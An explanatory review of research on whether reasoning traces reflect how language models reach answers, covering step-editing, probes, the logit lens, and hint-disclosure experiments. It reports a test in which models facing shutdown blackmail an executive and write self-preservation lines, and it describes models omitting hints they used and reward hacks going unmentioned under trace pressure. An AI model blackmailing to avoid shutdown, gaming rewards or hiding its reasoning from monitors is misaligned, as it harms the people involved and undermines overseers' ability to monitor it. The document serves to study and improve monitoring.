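These shares probably include steps that matter later. The score depends on forced answers, so it measures only a step's effect on an answer given immediately afterwards. A line like "let me convert this to decimal first" contains no result, and could score close to zero even if the rest of the solution follows from it.

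### Self-checks the model ignores

Some decorative steps are self-checks. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, a model has to find the side length of a regular octagon made by cutting the corners off a 10-inch square. It calculates 10√2 − 10 ≈ 4.142 and rounds it to 4.14. It then writes "Wait", recalculates the same expression "more accurately" with more decimal places, and gets 4.14 again. Every step of the check scored below 0.005.

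A low score is better evidence of an empty check than an unchanged answer is, because the score is low only when the sufficiency effect is low. This means the correct recalculation barely helped the model even when it needed the help, after the researchers had corrupted the earlier numbers.

Zhao and colleagues then tried to make models use such steps by steering, which means adding a fixed list of numbers to a model's activations while it runs. They averaged the activations at the end of high-scoring steps, did the same for low-scoring steps, and took the difference as a "TrueThinking" direction. They tested it in two situations:

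- The model had answered correctly despite an altered step. Adding the direction at that step should make the model follow the error and get the answer wrong.
- The altered step had misled the model. Subtracting the direction should make it disregard the step and get the answer right.

Adding the direction made the distilled Qwen model follow the error in 50% to 56% of cases, depending on the dataset, while adding a random direction of the same size did so in at most 4%. The effect was weaker in a Llama model, at 14% to 38%. The researchers had found the direction using competition problems, but it also worked on other datasets, which suggests that the effect isn't specific to one kind of problem.

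The evidence from subtracting the direction is less convincing. Subtracting it corrected 35% to 91% of the wrong answers across the models and datasets, but random directions corrected 21% to 77%. Many of these answers seem to have been so finely balanced that almost any disturbance could change them. All these figures come from whichever layer worked best, which inflates the results for every method.

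Zhao and colleagues studied cases where a model had written a correct self-check but still followed an earlier error to a wrong answer. Adding the direction to the check corrected the answer in at most about 51% of these cases. Given how often random directions also fixed wrong answers, some of those corrections may have little to do with the check. Still, the result suggests that a model can have a correct check in its context and lack only the tendency to use it.

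### Which sentences change the outcome

Resampling can detect effects that take many lines to appear. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) applied it to a distilled 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. For each sentence, they had the model finish the trace 100 times with the sentence in place and 100 times from just before it. From the second group, they kept the runs in which the model replaced the sentence with one that had a different meaning. They defined the sentence's importance as the KL divergence between the distributions of final answers in the first group and the kept runs, which is 0 when the distributions are identical and larger the more they differ.

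Sentences that set out a plan, expressed doubt or backtracked had the most influence on the final answer. When Bogdan and colleagues used forced answers on the same traces, calculations had the most influence. Both results can be right, because a forced answer changes most when the model has just worked out a number, but the model will usually do that calculation anyway once the plan is in place.

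One problem is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model counts four bits for each of the five digits, which makes 20. But the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three, so the answer is 19. In sentence 13, the model writes that it will convert the number to decimal and then to binary, and its chance of eventually getting 19 rises sharply. Forcing an answer at that point shows none of this rise, because the model hasn't done the conversion yet.

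Bogdan and colleagues studied 20 traces from ten problems, which they chose because the model solved them between 25% and 75% of the time. The results therefore don't show how much planning matters on problems that a model nearly always gets right. As a cross-check, they blocked the model from attending to one sentence at a time and measured the effect on later sentences. The two methods' results correlated only weakly, at 0.20 on average.

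The model can also restate a sentence's content later in the trace after the sentence has been removed. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) handled this by resampling repeatedly until the content stayed out of the rest of the trace. The paper used a test in which a model acting as an email assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models then resort to blackmail, and their traces contain lines like "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations."

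The statements about self-preservation were easy to remove, and removing them barely changed how likely the model was to choose blackmail (a KL divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003). Sentences about planning the blackmail had a larger effect, but this became clear only after the researchers excluded traces where the removed content had returned. Stated self-preservation motives therefore seem to have little effect on the decision, though Macar and colleagues rightly add that self-preservation could still influence the model without appearing in the text.

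Resampling takes a lot of compute, and even 100 runs give an imprecise estimate. If a model is right half the time, the standard error of its measured accuracy over 100 runs is 5 percentage points, and about 7 for the difference between two such measurements. An apparent 10-point shift from one sentence may therefore be due to chance. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) compared continuing from a point in a trace with starting again under the same total token budget, and found only 1 case in 178 where the existing text provided something a fresh start could not reproduce. This suggests that a seemingly pivotal sentence may often only save the model some computation.

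### Removing a step from the model's weights

Editing the text leaves the model's knowledge intact, as in the √144 example. In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) instead altered the model's parameters to make it less likely to produce a step's content. They then asked it the question again, without a reasoning trace, and checked whether its answer had changed.

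In tests of four small models on multiple-choice questions about science, sports and general knowledge, unlearning at least one step changed the answer in 22% to 71% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. Inserting a mistake into the written trace changed it in 16% to 65% of cases. Unlearning had the larger effect in 12 of 16 comparisons, so tests on the text alone may miss steps that describe something the model relies on.

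Unlearning a step can also change the model's answers to other questions, so Tutek and colleagues checked 20 other questions from the same dataset. Between 95% and 99.5% of those answers stayed the same. This suggests that unlearning a single step rarely changes an answer by accident, but a trace counts as faithful if unlearning *any* of its steps changes the answer, and the traces had about five steps each. If each attempt had a 5% chance of changing the answer by accident, about 23% of traces would count as faithful through accidental changes alone. With a 0.5% chance, about 2.5% would.

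If unlearning a step doesn't change the answer, the unlearning may have failed, the model may have another valid route to the answer, or the step may be unfaithful. Tutek and colleagues therefore treat their figures as a lower bound on faithfulness. The method also covers only questions that the model answers the same way with and without a trace. It can show that a step describes knowledge the model uses, but not that writing the step down helped. People's ratings of how well a step supported the answer correlated at only 0.15 with the step's measured effect.

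### Objections to these tests

An edited trace is unlike anything the model would have written, so the model may react to the odd text rather than its meaning. In the blackmail test, for example, Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubts, ethical concerns or alternatives. Sentences written by hand or taken from other traces had little effect on the outcome, but when the model itself produced sentences with similar meanings at the same point, blackmail sometimes stopped altogether. An auditor who used only the handwritten sentences would have wrongly concluded that such thoughts don't affect whether the model blackmails.

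The objection is weaker for mathematics, where handwritten insertions usually did affect what the model wrote next. They had no effect in 9.2% of cases, compared with 32.3% for the model's own sentences. But small numerical edits can still produce nonsense. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, shifting the numbers in a trigonometric identity also changed its exponents, turning cos² x into cos⁴ x. A model may disregard the altered step simply because it is wrong.

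Models rarely report that someone has tampered with their traces. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, tested four large open models and found that they detected edits no better than chance without a warning and only slightly better with one. When told that their trace contained one irrelevant inserted step, they found it in 42.5% to 89.5% of cases on one dataset. Text from an unrelated trace is therefore probably the riskiest kind of edit. A model might also react to an edit without being able to report it.

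Another objection is that many tiny effects could add up. Macar and colleagues found this in traces written under the influence of a misleading hint. They gave a model longer and longer portions of such a trace without showing it the hint, and the share of answers matching the hint usually rose gradually, with no single decisive sentence. A test of one sentence at a time could easily score every sentence in such a trace near zero.

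Zhao and colleagues' pruning experiment suggests that this isn't usually the case on mathematics problems. When they removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps from Nemotron3-Super-120B's traces all at once, the model kept most of its accuracy on MATH. Its accuracy fell quickly when they removed the highest-scoring steps instead. But later steps tend to score higher, so the remaining half may often have contained the answer or something close to it. The experiment shows that the model could do without the low-scoring steps once the others were written, but it doesn't show that the model could have written the others without them.

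The thresholds are arbitrary. Zhao and colleagues' steering results suggest that 0.005 may be too low, since directions built from steps scoring below 0.03 had almost no effect. Raising the threshold to 0.03 would probably classify most of the distilled Qwen model's steps on AIME as decorative. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) uses a different measure, and counts a step as consequential if it durably changes the expected outcome by at least 0.1. Percentages based on such different thresholds aren't comparable, so auditors should publish the whole distribution of scores.

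The evidence is less limited to small models than it was. Researchers have now measured the True-Thinking Score on some very large open models, which still produce many low-scoring steps. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports that fewer than 18% of steps were necessary in general-purpose models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, but that 54% were necessary for Gemini 2.5 Pro on school arithmetic. Some of the other steps may have been redundant rather than decorative. The steering and unlearning results still come from much smaller models.

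Problem difficulty may matter more than model size. Jia and Mu found that altered steps had less effect on easier tasks, and *Legibility is Not Interpretability* also found fewer consequential steps on easier datasets. MATH is easy for the strongest current models, so a large share of decorative steps there is weak evidence of what the same models do on problems they can barely solve.

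## Detecting when the model has settled on its answer

Editing a trace can show whether the text affects the answer, but not when the model settled on that answer. Making the model answer partway through gives an estimate, but it interrupts the model. With an open-weight model, an auditor can instead record the activations as the model writes and search them for the answer it will eventually give.

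### Two ways to read a coming answer

The first way is to train a probe. The auditor collects traces on multiple-choice questions, records the activations, and labels each trace with the option the model finally chose, whether or not it was right. The probe then learns to predict that option from the activations. The auditor runs the probe at every step of a new trace to see how the predicted probability of each option changes.

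The simplest probe uses the activations at a single token. Boppana and colleagues found that such a probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's final answer 31.9% of the time, barely better than chance (about 28%). Their own "attention probe" takes a weighted average of the activations at every token so far and learns the weights. It was right 88.0% of the time, averaged over all positions in the trace. Information about the answer therefore seems to be located at particular tokens.

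A probe this flexible might work out the answer by itself. Boppana and colleagues trained an identical probe on random labels, and it did no better than chance. This does little to rule out the problem, because no probe trained on random labels could predict real answers. The original probe's agreement with forced answers is more convincing, because forcing an answer involves no training.

The second way, the logit lens, needs no training. A model's last layer normally feeds into a fixed operation that turns activations into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies that operation to the activations of earlier layers. In the pens problem, where the answer is 69, an auditor could apply the logit lens at the end of line 1 and see how much probability "69" gets.

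Unlike the probe, the lens depends on what the model is about to write. At the end of line 1, the model is about to write line 2, not its answer, so "69" may get a low probability even if the model has already worked it out. The lens also reads one token at a time, which suits "69" or "B" but not an answer like √65/8.

### The gap between activations and text

The text of a trace might disclose the final answer as early as the attention probe or forced answering does, so neither method shows by itself that the trace is performative. Boppana and colleagues therefore compared predictions of the final answer from the attention probe, forced answering, and a trace reader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, at each point in a trace. They told the trace reader not to solve the question, to treat an option as neutral if the text only discussed it, and to reply "N/A" if the text showed no preference yet.

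The comparison covered DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion), using questions from MMLU, which mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which requires graduate-level science and several steps of reasoning. On MMLU, the probe and the forced answer were accurate from the start of the trace, while the trace reader caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started with low accuracy and improved together.

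To put a number on this, they measured how fast each method's accuracy rose over the trace and took the difference. Suppose the probe's accuracy rises from 0.85 to 0.95 while the trace reader's rises from 0.40 to 0.95. The gains are 0.10 and 0.55, so the "performativity rate" is about 0.45. These are the measured rates:

| Model and questions | Probe against trace reader | Forced answer against trace reader |
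|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

A rate of 0.417 does not mean that 41.7% of traces are performative. It also doesn't measure the gap between the two accuracy curves, because curves that rise in parallel give a rate of zero however far apart they are.

The contrast between easy and hard questions is very clear for R1 and much weaker for GPT-OSS, whose rate on GPQA-Diamond is still more than half its rate on MMLU. The probe may partly explain the weaker contrast, because Boppana and colleagues trained it only on MMLU, and its accuracy on GPT-OSS's GPQA-Diamond traces was just 50.7%. But the forced answers show the same pattern, so GPT-OSS probably writes some performative text on hard questions.

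Some of R1's answers to hard questions were predictable early too. At the start of its GPQA-Diamond traces, the probe, the forced answer or both were right in about 60% of cases. With two independent random guesses among four options, at least one would be right 44% of the time.

The size of the gap also depends on the trace reader. The gap would be smaller if the reader guessed from faint hints or were allowed to solve the question. It is therefore best treated as a measure of what a cautious reader can learn from the text.

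### Larger models settle earlier

Boppana and colleagues repeated the MMLU test on four smaller Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's traces. The probe's accuracy, averaged over the whole trace, rose with size:

| Parameters | Average probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 55.4% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% |
| 14 billion | 71.8% |
| 32 billion | 73.4% |
| 671 billion (R1 itself) | 88.0% |

In the smallest model, the answer became easy to predict only in the second half of the trace. The smaller models also had a smaller gap between probe and trace reader early on. A natural explanation is that small models have to work through questions that R1 can answer from memory.

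The trend is less consistent than the averages suggest. The best probes for the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter models performed similarly, and for the 14-billion model, probes at most layers failed completely, perhaps because the training was unstable. R1 also differs from the other models in how DeepSeek trained it as well as in size. Its gap was large at first but closed faster than the smaller models' gaps.

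### Changes of course in confident traces

A model that has settled on an answer should rarely write a line like "Wait, that's wrong" unless the line is performative. Boppana and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash mark backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations in the traces as "inflection points". They called a trace highly confident if the probe gave the final answer a probability of at least 90% at every step. On MMLU, 215 of R1's 522 traces met this standard.

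Inflection points appeared in 2.0% of the steps in R1's highly confident traces and 4.5% in its other traces. For GPT-OSS, the figures were 5.3% and 9.6%. Boppana and colleagues conclude that inflection points mostly reflect real uncertainty, and write in their abstract that these points occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts of belief.

The data support "mostly" better than "almost exclusively". The published rates imply that about 15% of R1's inflection points, and about 10% of GPT-OSS's, came from highly confident traces. The remaining traces also need not contain a large shift, since a trace where the probe stayed at 85% throughout would count as less confident.

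If inflection points express changes of belief, they should also occur close to those changes. Boppana and colleagues looked for inflection points within ten steps of a 20-point shift in the probe's reading. On MMLU, R1 was twice as likely to reconsider after such a shift as at other times, but this did not hold on GPQA-Diamond. GPT-OSS gave conflicting results on the two sets of questions, and changing the window or the threshold changed the results substantially. A "wait" is therefore some evidence that the model was unsure at some point in the trace, but not that its answer was changing when the word appeared.

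### Comparing the two step by step

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (May 2026) uses the logit lens to compare a model's activations with its text at each step. It covers nine open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on seven benchmarks in mathematics, logic, planning, science and general knowledge. For each step, it records whether the lens gives the correct answer's token a probability above 0.3 and whether the correct answer has appeared in the text yet.

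The two matched on 61.9% of steps on average. The task mattered much more than the model, and agreement ranged from 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B on ProsQA, a planning benchmark, to 91.6% for a distilled 7-billion-parameter model on MMLU-Pro. The researchers then sorted 168,302 mismatches into five types:

| Type | What happens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulated step | The lens reading barely changes during a mismatched step | 58.0% |
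| Hidden reasoning | The reading jumps, but the text doesn't reach or drop the answer | 19.9% |
| Contradictory states | The lens and the text disagree with high confidence | 15.5% |
| Silent error correction | They disagree for several steps, then agree again without comment | 5.2% |
| Premature convergence | The lens locks onto the answer at least two steps before the text states it | 1.4% |

These types overlap a lot. Contradictory states and premature convergence nearly always rise and fall together, and the paper treats the scheme as descriptive.

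In one example of a confabulated step, a distilled 14-billion-parameter model had to find which of five runners had the highest average speed. The lens gave the right name a 97% probability from the first step. The model then correctly calculated the five speeds over ten more steps and named the same runner. By this measure, it had settled on its answer before doing the calculations.

The lens can miss the step that establishes an answer and respond only when the model states it. In one case of "hidden reasoning", Qwen2.5-14B was asked for the smallest value of an expression and wrote out an inequality showing that it was at least 16. The lens gave the answer a probability of 0.00 at that step and 1.00 at the next, where the model wrote "Therefore, the minimum value is 16". The reasoning wasn't hidden, since it was in the text.

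### The problem with tracking only the correct answer

The paper interprets the 58.0% as text written after the model has settled. Its measure can't fully support that interpretation, because it tracks only the correct answer's token. Three invented versions of the six-line pens trace illustrate this limitation. In the first and third, "69" appears in the text from line 3 onwards.

| What happens in the model | Lens reading for "69" | Steps that match | "Confabulated" steps |
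|---|---|---|---|
| It settles on 69 before line 1 | High throughout | 4 of 6 | Lines 1 and 2 |
| It settles on 59 before line 1 and argues for it | Low throughout | 6 of 6 | None |
| It works out 69 in line 3, but the lens misses it | Low throughout | 2 of 6 | Lines 3 to 6 |

The second case is completely performative, but it gets a perfect score because neither the lens nor the text ever reaches 69. This measure therefore wouldn't help an auditor find confident mistakes. In the third case, the model does work out its answer in the text, but four lines count as confabulated because the reading is flat and low.

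The third case is probably common. Gemma 3 27B's design compresses its probabilities, and all 5,880 of its mismatches were classified as confabulated steps. Excluding that model lowers the overall share only to 56.5%, but the lens also misses answers elsewhere. Patchscopes, another method of reading activations, found the correct answer at about a quarter of the steps where the lens did not.

The paper also estimates that 85% of confabulated steps came from traces where the lens did not lock onto the answer at least two steps early. The researchers take this to mean that confabulation is a separate problem from early commitment. It could equally mean that many of these steps did not follow an early commitment.

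Some uses of the label are sound. In a subset of 1,704 confabulated steps, the average probability of the correct answer was 0.85, so the model seemed to have the answer in those steps. The researchers also report that the answer never changed during confabulated steps, and argue that real checking would sometimes have changed it. But they defined a confabulated step as one where the reading barely moves, which excludes nearly every check that changed something.

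The 58.0% figure is also of little use for judging self-checks that follow an answer. In the first row of the table, the recheck in lines 4 to 6 counts as matched because the lens and the text both already give 69 by then.

### Replacing the text of a confabulated step

The paper's donor-text test measures more directly whether these steps matter. The researchers took 1,733 traces in which confabulated steps were the only notable kind of mismatch. They replaced one such step with text of the same length from a different trace, left the rest intact, and had the model answer. Accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Replacing a nearby step lowered it by 2.0 points, and replacing a random one lowered it by 2.1.

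So the confabulated steps mattered only slightly less than the others on average, because replacing any single step did very little harm. The effect varied by task, however. On PrOntoQA, a set of logic problems, replacing a confabulated step lowered accuracy by 8.8 points. Text that a later step repeats could also pass this test, as the previous section explained.

In a second test, the researchers cut the trace at a confabulated step and made the model answer. Accuracy was 7.8 points higher than after a cut at a random step. This comparison favours the confabulated step, because the researchers chose the one where the correct answer had the highest probability. The advantage fell to 2.8 points when compared with a cut one or two steps away, and it vanished on MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond, where the model is more likely to still be working on the answer.

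### Small models that need their traces

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, reach a more favourable result for traces, although their main subject is language drift, in which a model's reasoning moves away from ordinary human language during training. They trained small Llama, Gemma and Qwen models (1 to 1.5 billion parameters) on school arithmetic. Half the runs used reinforcement learning that rewarded only the answer, and half used worked solutions.

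To rule out performative reasoning, Sullivan and Koller gave each model the first tenth of its own trace, then the first two tenths, and so on, and recorded the probability of its original final answer each time. A model that had settled early should give that answer a high probability from the start. In nearly all the models, the probability instead rose as more of the trace was included. The exception was a set of Gemma models trained on worked solutions and saved when their accuracy matched that of the models trained with reinforcement learning.

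This test tracks the model's own answer, right or wrong, so it avoids the main weakness of the lens study. That matters here because the Gemma models trained with reinforcement learning solved only 12% of the problems.

Sullivan and Koller also swapped in traces of similar length from other problems. In models trained with reinforcement learning, the swap lowered the probability of the original answer by roughly 0.4 on average for Gemma, 0.6 for Llama and 0.9 for Qwen. The models were therefore not just using the trace as space to calculate in, as some models do with rows of dots.

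Neither test shows that most lines of a trace matter. A full trace usually ends by stating the answer, so a model that copied the last number would pass the first test. It would also pass the second, because a swapped trace gives it a different number to copy. The model could also have settled early on some problems without this showing in the averages. Still, these models could hardly have produced most of the right answers in advance. Before training, Llama's first answer was right 6% of the time and Gemma's 2%.

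The main finding about drift also matters for the gap measure. When Sullivan and Koller had three other small models guess the answer from part of a trace, the guesses were worse on traces from Llama and Gemma models trained with reinforcement learning than on traces from the same models trained on worked solutions. One Llama trace includes the sentence "The total cost of the dog is $100," which refers to the cost of grooming the dog. If a trace reader can't follow such text, a probe will predict the answer sooner than the reader even while the model is still deliberating, and the auditor may mistake unclear writing for performative reasoning.

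### Decorative checks and genuine "aha" moments

The previous section described self-checks that models ignored, while Boppana and colleagues found that changes of course tend to be genuine. The studies seem to conflict, but they measure different things:

| Study | Models and tasks | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Open models of many sizes, mathematics | The effect of one step on an immediate answer | Many steps, including some self-checks, have almost none |
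| Boppana and colleagues | Two large models, multiple-choice questions | How early the answer is predictable, and where changes of course occur | A large gap on easy questions; fewer changes of course in confident traces |
| *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* | Nine models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, mixed tasks | Whether the lens and the text reach the correct answer together | They match on 61.9% of steps |
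| Sullivan and Koller | Models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, school arithmetic | How much the answer depends on the trace as a whole | Strongly, in nearly all models |

Zhao and colleagues' True-Thinking Score measures how a single step affects the answer, while Boppana and colleagues compare the kinds of trace in which changes of course appear. Suppose a model writes five rechecks because it is unsure, and four have no effect on the answer while one corrects a mistake. All five are a sign of genuine uncertainty, even though four are decorative.

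The studies also count different passages. Boppana and colleagues told their trace reader to mark only genuine changes of course. Zhao and colleagues' octagon example might well not have qualified, because the recheck gave 4.14 again. An audit that counted every "wait" would probably find a higher share of them empty than Boppana and colleagues did.

Task difficulty explains much of the rest. R1 can recall most MMLU answers, while a model with 1 billion parameters has to work through school arithmetic. Jia and Mu's finding that altered steps do more damage on harder tasks supports this. But difficulty doesn't explain everything, because Zhao and colleagues found few influential steps even on AIME, which was hard for the 7-billion-parameter model they tested, although their score can miss planning steps that take effect later. The most direct way to resolve the question would be to apply both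 the probe and the True-Thinking Score to the same rechecks.

### Is a decodable answer a settled one?

A probe can predict a model's answer before the model has settled on it. If a model answers B in 98 of 100 fresh attempts at a question, but only because its reasoning leads there each time, a good probe might still predict B from the question alone. On easy questions, the model's answer is also nearly always correct, so the probe may be detecting which option is true rather than which one the model has chosen.

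Forced answers help by showing that the model can already produce an answer, but they don't show that it is committed to that answer. If a probe is well calibrated, about one in ten of the answers it rates at 90% will differ from the final answer. R1 made such a switch on the Python question described earlier, going from the Python 2 answer to the Python 3 one. Boppana and colleagues' highly confident traces exclude these reversals, but only in hindsight, so an auditor who stops reading halfway can't know whether one is coming.

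On one problem from the ProsQA benchmark, the lens assigned more than 80% probability to a distilled 32-billion-parameter model's answer from the first step, yet the model wrote over 30 more steps. If the model had settled on its answer at the first step, it should have been able to answer almost immediately. But models that had to answer ProsQA questions without a trace were almost never right, while those that wrote one were right over 94% of the time. The lens may have picked up a word that was prominent in the question.

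The lens study offers some causal evidence that its readings are connected to the model's answer. The researchers removed the part of the activations that corresponds to the answer token and checked whether the final answer changed between right and wrong. The strongest effect was on ProsQA, where the answer changed 55% of the time, but that test had only 20 problems and the figure is for the most effective of four removal strengths. In some of the edited runs, the model kept repeating "ump", a fragment of the answer word. The edit may have left the model unable to spell its answer, which would not show when it had decided.

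A reading that stays high during a check doesn't show that the check was empty, because a sound check of a correct answer also leaves it high. To tell the two apart, the auditor has to plant an error and watch whether the reading recovers along with the answer.

An auditor therefore needs more than one high reading to call a trace performative. The reading should stay high to the end, forced answers from the same points should agree with it, and the text should present the model as undecided. The auditor can also resample from the point where the reading first becomes high. If 30 of 100 new endings reach a different answer, the model favored one answer at that point but had not settled on it.

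### Tools that turn activations into text

A probe detects only what the auditor trained it to detect. It can show that the model is heading toward the answer 69, but not that the model got there by copying a remark in the prompt. Several newer tools are meant to give more open-ended descriptions of what is in the activations.

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, measures how small changes in a middle layer affect the model's output, averages this over many positions, and uses the result to translate that layer's activations into words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved version, the J++ lens, in *Circuits Updates*. It sorts activations into groups, fits a separate translation to each, and mostly discards the groups that give poor results. In their tests, it was more reliable than the original at revealing intermediate values the model used in its reasoning. In the pens problem,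 the 84 that comes before 69 would be such a value. Ayonrinde and Lindsey ask readers to treat the work as preliminary.

A different approach uses Activation Oracles, which Anthropic introduced in December 2025. These are language models trained to answer questions about their own activations in ordinary language. An auditor could in principle ask one which answer the model was likely to give, without first listing the possible answers.

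Anthropic now treats this kind of work as urgent. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that the company's interpretability team has shifted from trying to understand models' mechanisms completely towards applications that could improve safety within 18 months. One reason is that written traces may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's trace is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

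Lindsey argues that these findings make it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that monitor activations directly. The team also uses interpretability to investigate misbehaviour after the fact, including recent cybersecurity incidents, often to find out what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

Auditors have difficulty checking what these tools produce. They can compare a probe's prediction with the model's final answer, which is how Boppana and colleagues could report 88.0%, but they have no similar reference for a sentence such as "the model is looking for reasons to support B". Like a sentence in a trace, it could be plausible but wrong, so the auditor has to test it by changing the activations or the prompt and seeing whether the model behaves as the description implies.

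## Influences the trace never mentions

Changing the prompt is also the most direct way to find a cause that the trace leaves out. In the version of the pens problem that includes the remark "my teacher got 71", the right answer is 69. Suppose a model answers 71, and its trace subtracts 13 pens instead of 15. Someone who reads that trace will find the slip and conclude that the model misread a number, because the trace doesn't mention the teacher's answer.

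Suppose an auditor runs the problem 100 times with the remark and 100 times without it. The model gives the wrong answer, 71, in 41 of the runs with the remark and in 1 of the runs without it. The remark probably accounts for about 40 of the 41 wrong answers, and if none of those traces mentions the teacher, nearly all of them omit something that decided the answer. The auditor still can't tell which of the 41 wrong answers the model would have given anyway. The auditor also had to suspect the remark to run this comparison.

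### The hint experiment

Anthropic published the best-known experiment of this kind in April 2025, building on Turpin and colleagues' work with reordered options. The researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, and made some of the hints deliberately wrong. In the milder versions, the hint was a remark that a Stanford professor had indicated an option, or fake metadata containing the answer. In a more worrying version, the researchers told the model that it had gained unauthorized access to the system, gave it the answer, and left it to decide whether to use the information.

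A hint counted as used if the model switched to the hinted option when the hint was present. In one case, Claude answered D to the plain question and C once the metadata pointed to C, and its trace never mentioned the metadata. The researchers then measured how often the trace disclosed a hint that the model had used:

| Hints | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| All types, on average | 25% | 39% |
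| The more worrying types | 41% | 19% |

Traces that left out the hint were substantially longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a preference for short answers doesn't explain the omissions. Traces also tended to mention the hint less often on harder questions.

The switching rule can overcount the answers a hint changed, because models also change their answers between attempts for no visible reason. Suppose 100 questions have four options each, and every hint points to an option the model did not choose before. With the hint, 30 answers move to the hinted option and 10 move to one of the other two. If chance switches spread evenly, each of those two options got about 5, so about 5 of the 30 switches to the hinted option are probably chance too, and the hint caused about 25. If 10 traces disclose the hint, the disclosure rate is 10/25 = 40%, compared with 10/30 = 33% without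 the correction.

Wrong hints give a cleaner test than correct ones. When the hint is correct, chance switches don't spread evenly across the answer options, because a model that got a question wrong may get it right on a second attempt without using the hint. Its trace then has no use of the hint to disclose.

The rule also excludes every case where the answer stayed the same. In *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity*, models kept their correct answer despite a misleading cue in 67% to 76% of cases, and many of those traces didn't mention the cue either. If the cue had no effect, the trace had no influence to report. But a single attempt can fail to show a partial effect. The teacher's remark raised the chance of answering 71 from 1% to 41%, but most attempts with the remark still did not end in 71.

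### What training did to disclosure

Anthropic's researchers noticed that traces that omitted a hint seldom helped the model reach its answer. They reasoned that a model trained on harder problems would have to rely more on its trace, and might then disclose hints more often. To test this, they trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on difficult mathematics and coding problems, rewarding only the outcome. The disclosure rate at first rose by a relative 63% on MMLU and 41% on GPQA. It then levelled off at 28% and 20% respectively, despite much more training.

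In another experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing the wrong answer that a hint pointed to. The models learned to do this on more than 99% of prompts, but in over half of the test environments they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. In one example, the model is asked which of four things increases the risk of cancer, and the hint points to fish. The model writes a long argument for fish and never mentions the hint.

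The second result is harder to dismiss than the first, since chance can't explain a model choosing the hinted wrong answer almost every time. It doesn't show that the models were concealing anything, although Anthropic writes that reasoning models "very often hide their true thought processes". The training rewarded the answer whatever the trace contained, so nothing encouraged the models to disclose the hint or to hide it.

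Training that acts on the trace can make omissions more common. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, which describes a small experimental run of this kind. During the run, the share of the model's reward hacks (exploits that earn the reward without doing the task as intended) that went unmentioned in the trace rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Signs of hacking in the solutions rose by a relative 26%, while words related to hacking became 61% less frequent. In a comparable run where training had no access to the trace, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. Pressure on the trace is therefore the likely cause, though the evidence comes from only two runs.

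### The same test on newer models

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1 are now old models, so we can't assume their disclosure rates of 25% and 39% hold for current ones. All three classifiers in Young's 2026 comparison, described earlier, rated over two thirds of the traces in which a hint had changed the answer as faithful. Those rates are much higher, but both the models and the scoring differed, so it isn't clear how much of the increase reflects better disclosure.

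There is better evidence that reasoning models are easier to monitor than standard ones. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* scored both kinds on how well their traces could be monitored. On prompts with a cue about unethically obtained information, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 43.8 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and R1 scored 32.8 points higher than DeepSeek-V3.

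The planted-hint test is becoming harder to run. Newer models still follow hints, but they follow wrong ones less often, which leaves fewer clean cases to score. For the leading closed models, outside researchers can score only a summary of the trace, which may omit a hint that the trace mentioned.

### Asking a question both ways round

Ordinary users rarely include the answer in their questions, so a model's behaviour with hints may not reflect normal use. Arcuschin and colleagues tested 15 leading models without hints. They asked questions in pairs, such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", where answering yes to both or no to both is a contradiction. They built 4,834 pairs from facts such as the locations of places and the release dates of films, and asked each model every question ten times.

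They flagged a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions. The table applies them to the earlier example in which Gemini 2.5 Flash usually answered no both when asked whether the Ajay River is south of the Salar de Arizaro and when asked the reverse:

| Condition | The Ajay River pair |
|---|---|
| Accuracy differs by at least 50 points between the two questions | 99% on one and at most 37% on the other, a gap of at least 62 points |
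| Answers to all questions of the same type lean towards yes or no by at least 5% | Answers to "south of" questions have to lean towards no |
| The correct answer to the less accurate question goes against that lean | The correct answer is yes |

The first condition excludes errors caused by ignorance. If a model wrongly placed the Ajay River in Chile, well south of the salt flat, it would get both questions wrong and the gap would be zero. The other two conditions check that the error fits a pattern across pairs.

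A consistent rule can give "no" as the answer to both questions. Gemini's second argument, that "south of" means little across continents, would justify "no" both times. But its first trace compares hemispheres, and by that comparison the answer to the reversed question has to be "yes".

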